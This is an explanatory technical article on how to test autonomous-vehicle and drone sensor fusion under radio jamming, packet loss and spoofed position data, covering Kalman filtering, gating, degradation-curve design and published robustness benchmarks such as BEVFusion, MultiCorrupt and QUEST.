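# Testing AI sensor fusion under jamming, packet loss and false position data

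## What is being tested, and how do jamming, packet loss and spoofing differ?

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one estimate of what is present and where it is. A self-driving car does this with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras capture rich detail and measure an object's direction accurately, but they estimate its distance poorly. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Radar does the same with radio waves, and is less sharp than lidar but more dependable in fog, rain and snow. Drones and delivery robots use similar mixtures of sensors. Many of these machines also rely on global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, and on telemetry, which is position, status and sensor data received over a communication link.

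The usual argument for sensor fusion is that sensors compensate for one another. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note that different sensors observe different aspects of a scene, and that several sensors observing the same thing allow cross-checks when one fails. To test how far this holds when the inputs are bad, engineers deliberately degrade them and measure how much worse detection and tracking become.

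Jamming means transmitting radio energy that hides a wanted signal, so that a receiver, radar or data link loses it or reads it badly. Packet loss means that data packets never arrive or arrive too late to use. Jamming, distance, buildings or a crowded channel can cause it. Spoofing means supplying a false but plausible signal or data message, so that the system accepts wrong values. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on attacks and defences for robots and vehicles, lists spoofing, jamming and data corruption in a single row of its threat table, with navigation failure among the consequences. That grouping is reasonable for a catalogue, but missing data and false data affect a fusion system differently, and a good result against one is weak evidence about the other.

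### One object, from sensor to track

Suppose a car is following a van towards a junction. The car has its own camera, lidar and radar, and the van broadcasts its GNSS position over a radio link once a second.

The camera records an image. The lidar and radar each send out a pulse and time the echo, and the distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. The van's GNSS receiver needs signals from at least four satellites because it solves for three position coordinates and the error of its own clock. It then transmits the result in a timestamped packet.

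Next, a detector, usually a neural network in current systems, turns the image or the cloud of laser points into a list of boxes. Each box has a centre (three coordinates), a length, width and height, a heading, a class such as "van" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

The car's tracker holds a track for the van, which consists of an identity number, an estimated position and velocity, and a measure of how uncertain these estimates are. It predicts the van's current position and then tries to match one of the new detections to the track. A common method discards detections too far from the prediction, then picks the pairing of tracks and detections with the smallest total distance. In a crowded scene this can swap the tracks of two pedestrians who cross paths, so some trackers spread the update over several plausible detections instead of using only one.

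A filter then combines the prediction with the matched detection, and the updated track goes to the software that plans the car's route. If no detection matches, the tracker "coasts", which means it moves the van's estimated position along the predicted path and raises the uncertainty. It deletes the track after a set number of misses. An unmatched detection may start a new track, which the tracker typically confirms only after several hits within a few frames.

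### Raw data, features or finished detections

Designers can combine the sensors at different points along this chain, and the choice affects what a degraded input can do.

Early fusion combines raw data before any machine learning is applied. Software might project the lidar points into the camera image, give each point the colour of the pixel it lands on, and pass the coloured points to one detector. Early fusion keeps the most information but needs precise timing and alignment. If the camera's mounting angle is off by a thousandth of a radian, a point 100 m away lands 10 cm from where it should.

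Mid-level fusion combines learned features. Each sensor has its own neural network, which converts the sensor's data into arrays of numbers that describe the scene. The system places these arrays on a shared map of the ground seen from above (a "bird's-eye view"), and another network identifies objects from the combined map. Nearly every step is learned, including how to weigh one sensor against another. Gammelli and colleagues recommend this level of fusion within a single vehicle.

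Late fusion combines finished detections or tracks. Each sensor's detector runs separately, and only the detectors use machine learning. Conventional statistical methods combine their outputs. The car adds the van's broadcast position to its estimate this way. Late fusion needs little bandwidth, which suits radio links, but it offers few chances to correct a detector's mistakes.

A statistical filter has an explicit step that compares each measurement with its expected value and can reject it. A feature-level network has no such step unless its designers add one, so whether it discounts a failing camera depends on its training data. Even late fusion depends on the networks, because the filter needs an uncertainty estimate for each detection. Gammelli and colleagues advise calibrating the detector's uncertainty estimates on held-out data until the filter's errors match their theoretical distribution.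 If those data are all clean, the calibration does not show whether the estimated uncertainty grows when the image gets worse.

### The Kalman filter, the innovation and the gate

The standard tool for the blending step is the Kalman filter, which describes what it knows by a best estimate and a variance (the square of the typical error). It alternates between two steps. The predict step moves the estimate forward with a model of motion and adds some variance, since the model is imperfect. The update step corrects the prediction with a measurement. For a single position along a road the update runs as follows, with P for the variance of the prediction and R for the variance of the sensor's random error:

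- innovation = measurement − predicted value
- S = P + R, the variance to expect in the innovation
- K = P / S, the gain
- new estimate = prediction + K × innovation
- new variance = (1 − K) × P

Suppose a van is estimated to be 90 m along the road, with a variance of 3 m², and is moving at a known 10 m/s. One second later the filter predicts 100 m. Imperfect motion adds 1 m² to the variance, making it 4 m², a typical error of 2 m. The van's message then reports a position of 102 m, measured by a sensor with a variance of 1 m². The innovation is 2 m, S is 5 m² and the gain is 0.8, so the new estimate is 101.6 m. Its variance falls to 0.8 m², a typical error of about 0.9 m. The estimate moves most of the way to the measurement because the sensor is more precise than the prediction. With a poor sensor, the gain would be small and the estimate would stay near 100 m.

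The innovation can also be used to flag suspect measurements. If the filter's assumptions are right, the innovation squared and divided by S should follow a chi-square distribution, and in one dimension 99 percent of genuine measurements give a value below 6.63. A tracker that uses this limit as its gate rejects any measurement above it, which in the example means any measurement more than 5.8 m from the prediction. For measurements with two components, such as a radar's range and bearing, the 99 percent limit is 9.21.

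### One model for three degradations

The textbook model of a measurement is z = Cx + δ. Here x is the true state of the object, C picks out the part of it that the sensor observes, and δ is a random error with zero mean and variance R. Adding a bias b, and the possibility that nothing arrives, covers all the cases:

z = Cx + b + δ, if the measurement arrives; otherwise there is no z.

Noise increases R, packet loss removes the measurement z, and spoofing makes b nonzero while the filter still treats it as zero. Jamming has no term of its own because its effect depends on its strength. Weak jamming usually makes measurements noisier, and strong enough jamming removes them.

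To compare the cases, suppose the van's true position is 101.5 m and the noisy and spoofed readings both happen to be 105 m.

| Case | Reading | New estimate | Actual error | Typical error the filter reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 102 m | 101.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.9 m |
| Noisy, R = 16 m² and the filter knows it | 105 m | 101.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.8 m |
| Packet lost | none | 100.0 m | 1.5 m | 2.0 m |
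| Spoofed by +3 m | 105 m | 104.0 m | 2.5 m | 0.9 m |

When noise rises or packets are lost, the estimate gets worse and the reported uncertainty grows, so downstream software can respond, for instance by slowing the car. After ten lost messages in a row, the typical error in this simple model is 3.6 m, and it would grow faster in a filter that also has to estimate the van's speed. The gate also widens, from 5.8 m to 9.6 m, so after an outage the tracker accepts readings it would have rejected before. A test programme that injects packet loss and false data only in separate runs does not cover this case.

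The filter reports the same 0.9 m uncertainty in the spoofed case as in the clean one, because the new variance depends on P and R, not on the measured value. A false reading that passes the gate therefore reduces the reported uncertainty exactly as much as a true one. A persistent bias makes this worse. One second later, the filter predicts 114 m, the true position is 111.5 m, and a reading with the same 3 m bias (and, for simplicity, no random error) gives 114.5 m. The innovation has dropped from 5 m to 0.5 m because the filter's estimate already includes most of the bias. The actual error rises to 2.8 m while the reported uncertainty falls to 0.8 m.

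Noise that the filter does not model would do the same damage in a single step. But random errors change sign from one reading to the next and tend to average out, whereas a bias does not.

The gate rejects crude falsehoods, after which the case resembles packet loss. A second sensor also helps, but its protection is limited. Suppose the car's lidar correctly measures 101.5 m and the van's message gives 104.5 m, each with a variance of 1 m². A filter that simply combines the two gives 103 m with a variance of 0.5 m², so the false message makes the result look more precise than the lidar reading alone. Comparing the two readings directly gives 3² / (1 + 1) = 4.5, which is still inside the 99 percent limit. If the 3 m difference persists, averaging it over two pairs of readings raises the figure to 9, which fails. For this reason, Gammelli and colleagues advise watching moving averages of each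 sensor's innovations as well as single values. With only two sources, however, the test can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong.

They also describe having the filter estimate the bias along with its other quantities. That works for a slowly drifting sensor when another source establishes the position. A filter that has only the van's messages cannot tell whether the van is 3 m further along or the message is 3 m off.

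False values can also arise without an attacker, because a badly calibrated sensor or a timing mistake produces a bias. Gammelli and colleagues give an example in which GNSS packets arrive 300 milliseconds late. At 10 m/s the van covers 3 m in that time, so a tracker that uses the arrival time instead of the message's timestamp introduces a 3 m error. The software therefore partly determines whether a fault produces missing data or false data.

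### Which inputs radio jamming reaches

Radio jamming directly affects equipment that receives radio signals, which in the systems discussed here means GNSS receivers, radars and data links. It does not blind cameras or lidar, because they use light (a strong light source can blind them, but that is a separate disturbance). Jamming can still cut off a camera's output if the camera is on another vehicle or a roadside mast and sends its data by radio.

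Many robustness benchmarks for fusion degrade only camera and lidar data. Their results are evidence of how fusion copes with bad input in general, but they do not measure performance under radio jamming, even where the degraded input is described as "noisy" or "missing".

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that the most capable AI models will probably need computing power outside the drone, and therefore a link that an enemy can jam or exploit. Smaller models can run on board without that link but are less capable. If present trends hold, GovAI expects it will take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best can run on most drones. Until then, a drone that loses its link may lose much of its ability to interpret its sensor data, along with any data that other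 platforms were sending. Running the model on board would not protect the drone's GNSS receiver from jamming or spoofing.

### How to score detection and tracking

Testers use a degradation curve to summarise how a degraded system behaves. It plots a performance measure against the severity of the degradation, so its shape depends on the measure they choose.

The usual measure of detection is average precision (AP). With a lower confidence threshold, a detector finds more of the real objects (higher recall) but usually produces more false alarms (lower precision). AP averages precision over the range of recall, so a perfect detector scores 1, or 100 percent. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough. In three dimensions, the overlap is the volume the boxes share divided by the volume they cover together, and the usual minimums are 0.5 and 0.7. When a degradation shifts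 boxes slightly, AP at 0.7 falls before AP at 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over object classes.

Tracking scores build on multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses, false positives and identity switches) to true objects, counted over all frames. With 100 true objects, 20 misses, 10 false positives and 2 switches, MOTA is 0.68. *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024) notes that MOTA has no lower limit, because there is no limit on the number of false positives. MOTA also depends on a single confidence threshold, and a developer can often raise the score by discarding uncertain detections.

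*3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) proposed average multi-object tracking accuracy (AMOTA) in response to this. Its version averages MOTA over 40 levels of recall and gives a score of zero at every level the tracker never reaches. nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, has a different version, which *SpOT* (2022) describes. At each recall level, this version excludes the misses that the level itself implies, rescales the remaining errors, and replaces negative scores with zero. At a recall of 0.8, the tracker above would get 0.85 instead of 0.68. *RoboSense* (2024), a dataset for robots in crowded places, uses the same per-level formula under the name sAMOTA. AMOTA figures from different benchmarks are therefore not always comparable, and replacing negative scores with zero hides how badly the worst trackers perform.

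Position error is the distance between an object's estimated and true positions. Its average is called multi-object tracking precision (MOTP), but the definition of MOTP varies. *RoboSense* averages distances, so lower is better, while the imaging-radar paper averages the overlap between boxes, so higher is better.

Track loss means the tracker has stopped following an object that is still there, either because it deleted the track or because the track has drifted too far from the object to match. Benchmarks often report it as the share of objects "mostly lost", by convention those followed for less than a fifth of their time in view. In any test with missing data, track loss should be reported alongside position error, because the average error covers only matched tracks. Under heavy packet loss, the hardest objects to track drop out of that average, so the mean position error can improve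 even as the tracker loses more objects.

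## How is a degradation test built, and how is its curve read?

A degradation test changes one input by a known amount and keeps everything else the same. Each severity tested gives one point on the degradation curve. For the car following the van, a tester could replay one recorded drive six times, deleting 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and then 50 percent of the van's messages, and score the tracker each time.

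### Fixing the system and choosing the severity

The tester first fixes the weights of the system's neural networks, its confidence threshold, the tracker's gate and the rule for deleting tracks. Retuning any of these at each severity would produce a curve that mixes results from different systems. The curve also depends on the training data. *CoST* (2025), a system in which vehicles share sensor features, was trained in ideal conditions and then tested with random errors in position and heading, so its curve shows how it handles faults absent from its training data. A network trained on those faults is a different system and needs its own curve.

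The severity variable should be a physical quantity that someone could also measure in the field, such as decibels of jamming-to-signal ratio, percent of packets lost, milliseconds of delay or metres of position error. Many benchmarks instead use levels such as "low", "mid" and "high", which their designers ranked by how bad the result looks. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, found that this ranking does not reliably predict difficulty. One kind of blur did the most harm at its lowest level and the least at its highest.

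A severity scale can also mix two quantities. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), a higher severity means both a stronger fault and more affected sensor channels, so the benchmark adds a variant that holds the share of channels fixed. Similarly, if a fusion test blurs one camera slightly at level 1 and four cameras heavily at level 3, readers can't tell from its curve whether the stronger blur or the number of blurred cameras reduced performance.

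Even a degradation level stated in physical units can leave open how the losses are spread over time. If 30 of the van's 100 messages go missing, they could be 30 isolated gaps or one silence of half a minute. In the simple filter from the previous section, one lost message gives a typical error of 2.0 m, and 30 in a row give 5.7 m. Bansal and Gangwani (2026), in *AgentComm-Bench*, measured the difference in a toy simulation where four robots on a 20-by-20 grid receive their destinations by radio. When each message had an independent 40 percent chance of being lost, sending every message twice raised the share of destinations reached from 55.0 to 86.1 percent. When the same 40 percent loss came in long bursts, sending twice raised the share only from 58.3 to 68.3 percent, because a burst usually removed both copies. *CooperScene* (2026), a benchmark that includes the behaviour of vehicle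 radio links, shows that packet loss and delay fluctuate over time, so a constant injected rate is a simplification.

### Writing the fault down

Another laboratory should be able to inject the same fault from its written description. *UAVBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2025), a collection of 50,000 simulated drone flights, describes each fault by its start time, type, duration and severity. In an invented example, "60 s, GNSS jamming, 30 s, severity 2" means that jamming starts 60 seconds into the flight and lasts 30 seconds. Each scenario also has a random seed so that others can reproduce it.

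Severity is the weak entry because it has no stated unit. A separate part of the scenario can give the jamming power in dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), but a receiver's response depends on the strength of the jamming relative to the wanted signal when both reach it. The specification should therefore give that ratio. UAVBench's automatic fault check requires only that the start time is not negative and that the severity is below a cap. As described, it would accept a fault that starts after the flight has ended.

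UAVBench's format is a reasonable starting point for a fusion test, which would also need to specify the affected sensor and the pattern of the fault over time. Its published results are not evidence about fusion, because Ferrag and colleagues scored language models on multiple-choice questions about the scenarios, and no drone flew or tracked anything under jamming.

### Same scenes, repeated runs

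Every severity level should use the same scenes. If the runs at 10 percent loss used a quiet road and those at 30 percent a busy junction, the curve would partly reflect the difference in traffic. Recorded data make this easy. The tester can alter the sensor data and keep the labels, because the true positions of the cars do not change when a camera fails. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) provides software that applies seven types of fault to existing driving datasets.

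Recordings are limited because the vehicle cannot react to the degraded input. In a simulator, a late message can change where a robot goes and what it encounters next. In Bansal and Gangwani's navigation task, a delay of 500 milliseconds cut the share of destinations reached from 96.7 to 65.8 percent because the robots were heading for outdated targets.

Random faults also need repeated runs. Deleting 30 percent of the van's messages does little harm if the losses happen on a straight road, but more if they happen during a turn. Bansal and Gangwani ran 30 episodes at each of 11 severities and reported the mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation describes how much single runs vary, and dividing it by the square root of the number of runs gives the uncertainty of the mean. With 30 runs and a standard deviation of 11 points, the mean is uncertain by about 2 points, so a 1-point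 dip is weak evidence of a real decline.

Using the same seeds at every severity also allows a run-by-run comparison, which can help trace the cause when performance improves at a higher severity. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, one model succeeded in 67.5, 66.0 and 70.5 percent of runs as the severity of distracting objects rose from level 1 to level 3. The benchmark flags such reversals and lists the tasks and seeds whose outcomes changed.

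The tester also needs two reference scores from the same scenes, one for clean input and one for the fallback baseline. The fallback baseline matters because, according to the 2022 benchmark, a fusion system that loses one sensor should do no worse than a system that uses only the other. Bansal and Gangwani recommend reporting clean performance, the drop under at least three impairments, at least one full curve, any changes in the ranking of methods, and the amount of data sent. They do not explicitly include the fallback baseline, which seems to me an omission, since one of their main findings depends on it.

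Most tests inject one fault at a time, mainly because testing combinations takes too many runs. Six kinds of fault at 11 levels each, including zero, make 61 distinct conditions if tested separately and about 1.8 million in every combination. But faults do occur together, and they can interact. For example, delayed messages worsen the misalignment of moving objects, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse2comm*. They test packet loss, delay and misalignment separately and then in one mixed setting, which is a sensible compromise.

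### Averages over the curve

A benchmark with many faults and levels usually condenses its curves into one number. The 2022 lidar-camera benchmark averages performance over the levels of each fault type, and then over the types:

mean robust performance = (1/D) × Σ_d [ (1/L) × Σ_l P(d, l) ]

R = mean robust performance / P_clean

D is the number of fault types, L is the number of severity levels, P(d, l) is the score under fault d at level l, and P_clean is the score on clean input. Retention for a single condition is P(d, l) / P_clean, and R is the average retention.

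TransFusion, one of the lidar-camera detectors in the benchmark, has a clean mAP of 66.9 on nuScenes and a mean robust performance of 52.8, so R is 0.79. This overall figure describes none of the faults well, since R is 0.98 for camera faults alone and 0.40 for lidar faults alone. It also depends on how many faults of each kind the designers included. The published 52.8 matches the average of only six of the seven fault types. Including the seventh, in which the lidar misses some objects, lowers the average to 50.2 and R to 0.75.

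A ratio can also rank systems misleadingly. MVX-Net has an R of 0.63 and PointAugmenting 0.72, yet MVX-Net has the higher average mAP under faults (38.4 against 33.7). Its R is lower because its clean score is higher (61.0 against 46.9). When the benchmark's developers trained MVX-Net further on camera faults, R rose to 0.69, but part of the increase came from a drop in the clean score to 59.4. With the original clean score as the denominator, R would be 0.67.

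Averaging over severity levels loses the shape of the curve. Here are two invented systems, scored in AP, with a fallback baseline of 50:

| Packets lost | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | Mean, 10–50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 76 | 70 | 64 | 58 | 52 | 64 |
| System B | 80 | 80 | 79 | 78 | 42 | 41 | 64 |

Both systems have an R of 0.8. System A declines gradually and always beats the fallback baseline. System B barely changes up to 30 percent loss, but beyond that it is worse than having no fusion. B is the better choice if losses stay below 30 percent and A is better if they often reach 40, so the choice depends on how likely each severity is in operation. The plain average treats all five levels as equally likely. The average also depends on where the tester stops. Over the first three degraded levels, A averages 70 and B averages 79.

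Some summary measures keep part of this information. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark for models that estimate one quantity from other sensors, tests 20 severity levels and reports an average error, a relative error and a crossing severity. The crossing severity comes from the weakest combination of fault and input channel, because an average across combinations could hide an early collapse in that one. The forecasting benchmark averages over severity, then takes the score for the worst fault type instead of the mean across types. Either approach is a useful addition, though I would still want to see the curve.

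### Plateau, knee, collapse and floor

System B's curve has all four features of a typical failure curve. The plateau is the range where performance stays close to the clean score, here up to 30 percent loss. The knee is the point where the curve bends downwards, and the collapse is the steep fall after it, here between 30 and 40 percent loss. The floor is the score below which performance barely falls with further degradation, here about 41.

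The crossing point is the severity at which fusion becomes worse than the fallback baseline. For System B, it lies somewhere between 30 and 40 percent. A straight line between the two scores would put it at 37.8 percent, but the actual drop below the baseline could happen anywhere in that interval. The tester should therefore report the interval or test more levels inside it. System A has no crossing point within the tested range, but it could still have one at 60 percent.

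The number of levels a test needs depends on the shape of the curve. The 2022 benchmark first tried nine levels of "stuck" data, in which 10 to 90 percent of frames repeat an old image or laser scan. Performance fell in a straight line, so the benchmark kept only the 50 percent level. One level is enough for a straight line because the midpoint equals the average. For System B, the midpoint is 78 and the average is 64, so testing only the midpoint would overstate its average performance.

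Testing only at maximum severity can also hide the difference between sudden and gradual decline. In Bansal and Gangwani's navigation task, outdated memory and reduced bandwidth both ended in near-total failure, with performance drops of 97.4 and 96.3 percent. Performance fell sharply when the memory was eight steps old, but declined gradually as bandwidth shrank. A designer could set an alarm to go off before memory gets that old, but would have to use judgement to choose a threshold for bandwidth.

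The choice of performance measure can affect whether a plateau appears. *CoopOcc* (2026) divides the space around a vehicle into small cells and predicts which are occupied and by what. As the delay of shared data rose from 0 to 1,000 milliseconds, the score for occupied space stayed between 76.46 and 76.57 percent, while the score that also requires the right class of object fell from 62.75 to 60.29 percent. The score for occupied space probably stayed flat because most occupied cells belong to things that do not move, such as buildings, so delay hardly affects it.

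The floor of a degradation curve can mean different things for safety. A system that ignores a dead source should settle at its fallback baseline, but all three lidar-camera systems in the 2022 benchmark scored zero when every lidar point was removed, although their cameras still worked. In Bansal and Gangwani's perception task, four robots merge their detections by keeping the maximum value in each cell. Missing messages do no harm, because each robot already detects the objects in its own area, but a false detection always survives the merge. The score fell to 14.0 with corrupted data, compared with 95.8 with no communication. This is a toy case with a crude merging rule, but it shows that a fusion system can score far below its fallback baseline.

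Two systems' curves can also cross. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) compares a new method with an existing one, LRCP. LRCP has the higher AP with little or no delay, the two are comparable at about 300 milliseconds, and the new method is better at 500. A claim that one of them is "more robust" therefore needs to include the severity at which it holds.

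### A worked example: packet loss in QUEST

*QUEST* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested a car that receives data from a roadside camera. Both the car and the roadside unit run a camera-based detector. For each likely object, the roadside unit sends a "query", a compact list of learned features, and the car combines these queries with its own. Fan and colleagues deleted 30, 50 and 70 percent of the queries and scored the result on 3,316 pairs of images from real roads. The AP values below use a minimum overlap of 0.3, measured from above, which is lenient.

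The last column gives the retained fusion gain, which is the share of the benefit from fusion that survives:

retained fusion gain = (P_degraded − P_fallback) / (P_clean − P_fallback)

| Queries lost | AP | Retention | Gain over vehicle alone | Retained fusion gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.4 | 100% | 21.6 | 100% |
| 30% | 33.7 | 86% | 15.9 | 74% |
| 50% | 29.7 | 75% | 11.9 | 55% |
| 70% | 25.9 | 66% | 8.1 | 37.5% |
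| Vehicle alone | 17.8 | 45% | 0 | 0% |

Fan and colleagues write that the system maintains about 70 percent of its performance at 70 percent loss. On this measure it maintains 66 percent, but that figure makes the system look more robust than it is, because the car would keep 45 percent of the clean score with no roadside unit. The radio link adds 21.6 points to the score without the unit, and only 8.1 of those points remain at 70 percent loss.

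The curve has no knee in the tested range. The retained gain stays slightly above the share of queries that arrive: 74 percent of the gain with 70 percent of the queries, 55 percent with 50 percent, and 37.5 percent with 30 percent. This fits the design, in which each query describes one object, so when a query is lost, the car loses at most the help it would have had with that object. A design that sends one large feature map might behave quite differently when parts of the map go missing.

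Fan and colleagues report three other versions of AP for the same runs, using a stricter overlap requirement or full three-dimensional boxes. Across all four versions, retention at 70 percent loss ranges from 66 to 82 percent and the retained gain from 30 to 47 percent. The table gives one value per setting, with no spread over repeated deletions, and includes no run with every query deleted. The vehicle-only row comes from a separate detector, so the assumption that QUEST's AP would level off at 17.8 with every query deleted is plausible but untested.

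The result dates from 2023, and later systems have shown smaller drops in AP. *Assemble the Puzzle* (2025) reports a drop of 0.6 points when 30 percent of packets are lost, compared with 5.7 points here, but it uses different datasets and a different overlap standard.

Retained fusion gain also helps to interpret a very flat curve. TransFusion withstands camera faults mainly because it makes little use of its cameras, which add only about 1.5 points to its score on nuScenes' combined detection measure. Under camera faults, that score falls from 70.9 to 70.1. This is a retention of 99 percent, but the lost points are roughly half of what the cameras contribute.

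The measure becomes unstable when the gain is this small, because a change of a few tenths of a point alters it greatly. The measure is undefined when fusion brings no gain on clean input, as in Bansal and Gangwani's perception task. In both cases, the tester should report the difference from the fallback baseline in points.

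## Does fusion still help when a camera or lidar is noisy or failing?

Fusion usually helps when a camera degrades, but often by only a point or two. Some faults make a fused detector score lower than one good sensor would alone. The size of the drop depends on how the network combines its sensors and on the kinds of bad input it was trained on.

### Two sensors on one map

Most of the detectors in this section use mid-level fusion on a shared bird's-eye-view map. *BEVFusion* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical version. Laser points already have three-dimensional positions, so the lidar network only has to group them into cells and compute features for each cell. A camera image contains no distances, so the camera network estimates how far away each part of the image is and uses those estimates to place the image features on the map.

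This gives two grids that cover the same ground. For every cell, the detector joins the camera features to the lidar features, blends them with a learned filter and scales each feature by a weight computed from the whole merged grid. A final network turns that grid into bounding boxes.

On clean nuScenes data, one of Liang and colleagues' detectors reached an mAP of 67.9 with both sensors, 64.9 with lidar alone and 22.7 with cameras alone. When they removed every camera except the front one, the fused detector scored 65.1, just above lidar alone. Most of the detector's accuracy comes from lidar, so losing the lidar can lower it much more than losing cameras.

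### When a bad sensor is worse than a missing one

If the software knows that a camera is dead, it can skip the camera features and use only the lidar's. A corrupted image doesn't alert the software to a fault. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) points out that the image still produces features of the expected shape, which the detector processes like any others.

These features can also be misleading. If darkness makes the distance estimates inaccurate, a real car's features land in the wrong cells of the map. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this in a camera-only detector. Its score fell most in simulated snow and darkness, which also disturbed its distance estimates the most.

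Thai and colleagues tested MoME, a detector that sends each candidate object to a camera specialist, a lidar specialist or a joint one. Its mAP was 71.2 on clean data and 42.4 with every lidar point removed. Under simulated crosstalk, in which interference between lidars adds false points, its mAP was 10.8, about a quarter of its score with no lidar data.

This may reflect a weakness of MoME, or the way the false points were generated, more than a general rule. Three other detectors have published crosstalk scores between 67 and 69 on nuScenes, although those scores are averages over five severity levels and Thai and colleagues tested MoME at only one.

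The 2024 benchmark by Xie and colleagues has a milder example with cameras. It uses the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in each box's position, size, heading, speed and attributes. NDS runs from 0 to 1, though some papers multiply both NDS and mAP by 100. All the scores below come from detectors called BEVFusion, tested with clean lidar data.

| Detector | Camera input | NDS |
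|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | none | 0.6928 |
| Fused | clean | 0.7138 |
| Fused | motion blur | 0.6977 |
| Fused | some cameras missing | 0.6963 |
| Fused | all images black | 0.6802 |
| Fused | dark images | 0.6787 |

In the results from Xie and colleagues, darkness lowered the fused detector's score from 0.7138 to 0.6787. It kept 95 percent of its clean score but did worse than a separate detector trained on lidar alone, which scored 0.6928. With blurred images or missing cameras, the fused detector still beat the lidar-only detector, but only by about 0.005 or less. Xie and colleagues describe the effect of darkness as a drop from 0.6928 to 0.6787, which could be misread as the clean and dark scores of one detector.

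Dark images also did slightly more damage than completely black ones. The gap is only 0.0015, too small to mean much without repeated runs.

### Removing a sensor altogether

A fused detector can fail without lidar even if its camera network does not depend on lidar data, although Liang and colleagues argued that this independence should keep it working. *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) tested another group's detector, which has a two-stream design similar to Liang's and is also called BEVFusion. With cameras alone, its mAP was 0.011. Its camera network still worked, but the later layers had learned to process camera and lidar features together.

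Essl and colleagues froze the networks that process each sensor and retrained those later layers on a shuffled mixture in which every scene appears with both sensors, with lidar only and with cameras only. Their detector, SB-BEVFusion, merges the features from both sensors when both are available. When one is missing, it passes on the other's features unchanged.

They tried four ways of merging:

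- averaging the two sensors' values;
- keeping the larger value;
- cross-attention, in which the network looks up relevant camera features for each lidar feature and adds them;
- "progressive decay", which adds a shrinking share of one sensor's features to the other's as training goes on.

Averaging is the default. The table lists its mAP next to those of the original BEVFusion and UniBEV, a 2024 design meant to run on either sensor.

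| Sensors available | SB-BEVFusion | BEVFusion | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.674 | 0.669 | 0.642 |
| Lidar only | 0.645 | 0.564 | 0.582 |
| Cameras only | 0.200 | 0.011 | 0.350 |

With the new training, missing cameras lowered the score by 2.9 points instead of 10.5. Camera-only operation is a harder test, in which UniBEV keeps 55 percent of its clean score, compared with 30 percent for SB-BEVFusion. Essl and colleagues suspect that UniBEV's advantage comes from the attention step it uses to convert images into map features. They left BEVFusion's camera network frozen, so their training could not improve that conversion.

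These tests also identify the missing sensor for the detector. A car would need its own fault detection to do that, and a camera that sends dark or blurred images would still count as available.

### Ten kinds of corruption

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies ten degradations to nuScenes, each at three severities. Darkness, excess brightness and missing images affect only the cameras. Missing points and missing laser beams affect only the lidar. Fog, snow, motion blur, frozen frames and misalignment affect both.

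Most of the severity scales use quantities measurable on a road. Fog cuts visibility to 300, 150 and 50 m, snow falls at 5, 35 and 70 mm per hour, and the lidar keeps 16, 8 and 4 of its 32 beams. The misalignment scale is less clear, because the angle (1, 2 and 3 degrees) and the share of affected data (20, 40 and 60 percent) rise together.

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested five detectors and found that CMT held up best, followed by SparseFusion. They attribute CMT's result to training with randomly missing sensors, and SparseFusion's to its separate camera and lidar branches, which exchange little information before the final prediction. TransFusion did poorly when the lidar data were bad because it picks its candidate objects from lidar alone. These explanations are plausible, but the detectors differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot isolate any single cause.

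The top two detectors perform very differently in a harsher test that removes all lidar points. CMT has an mAP of 38.3 and SparseFusion has 0, according to Thai and colleagues' comparison of published results. Separate branches may stop partial corruption from spreading, but they do not by themselves let a detector work with only one sensor.

Essl and colleagues used five of the ten degradations: fewer beams, fog, motion blur, misalignment and frozen frames. Training with missing sensors helped much less under these degradations than when a sensor was missing. Averaged over the 15 conditions, NDS was 0.527 for the original BEVFusion and 0.532 for SB-BEVFusion with averaging. With the cameras removed, the same change in training had raised NDS from 0.536 to 0.696.

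Essl and colleagues prefer averaging because it has the highest average retention, 0.768 against 0.766 for UniBEV, but this choice is also open to question. Dividing averaging's mean score under corruption by its published clean score gives 0.763, which would put UniBEV first. When methods are ranked by score instead of retention, keeping the larger value does best, at 0.538, and progressive decay does worst, at 0.487, which is lower than the original detector.

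The best design also varies with the fault. When the lidar had only 4 beams left, UniBEV scored 0.398 and SB-BEVFusion with averaging scored 0.319. Essl and colleagues report no single-sensor scores under these corruptions, so their results do not show how severe a corruption must be before fusion stops helping.

### Frames lost at the sensor

Two faults can do different amounts of damage even when they remove the same number of images. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested networks that draw lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road edges from sensor data. In the "camera crash" test, 2, 4 or 5 of the car's six cameras stop working. In the "frame lost" test, images go missing at random with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6, so the share of missing images is the same on average.

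With clean lidar data, the MapTR network's mAP fell from 62.5 to 39.1 when cameras crashed and to 36.3 when frames were randomly lost. The HIMap network's score fell from 74.3 to 28.3 with crashed cameras and to 26.2 with lost frames. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks need continuous images from several directions.

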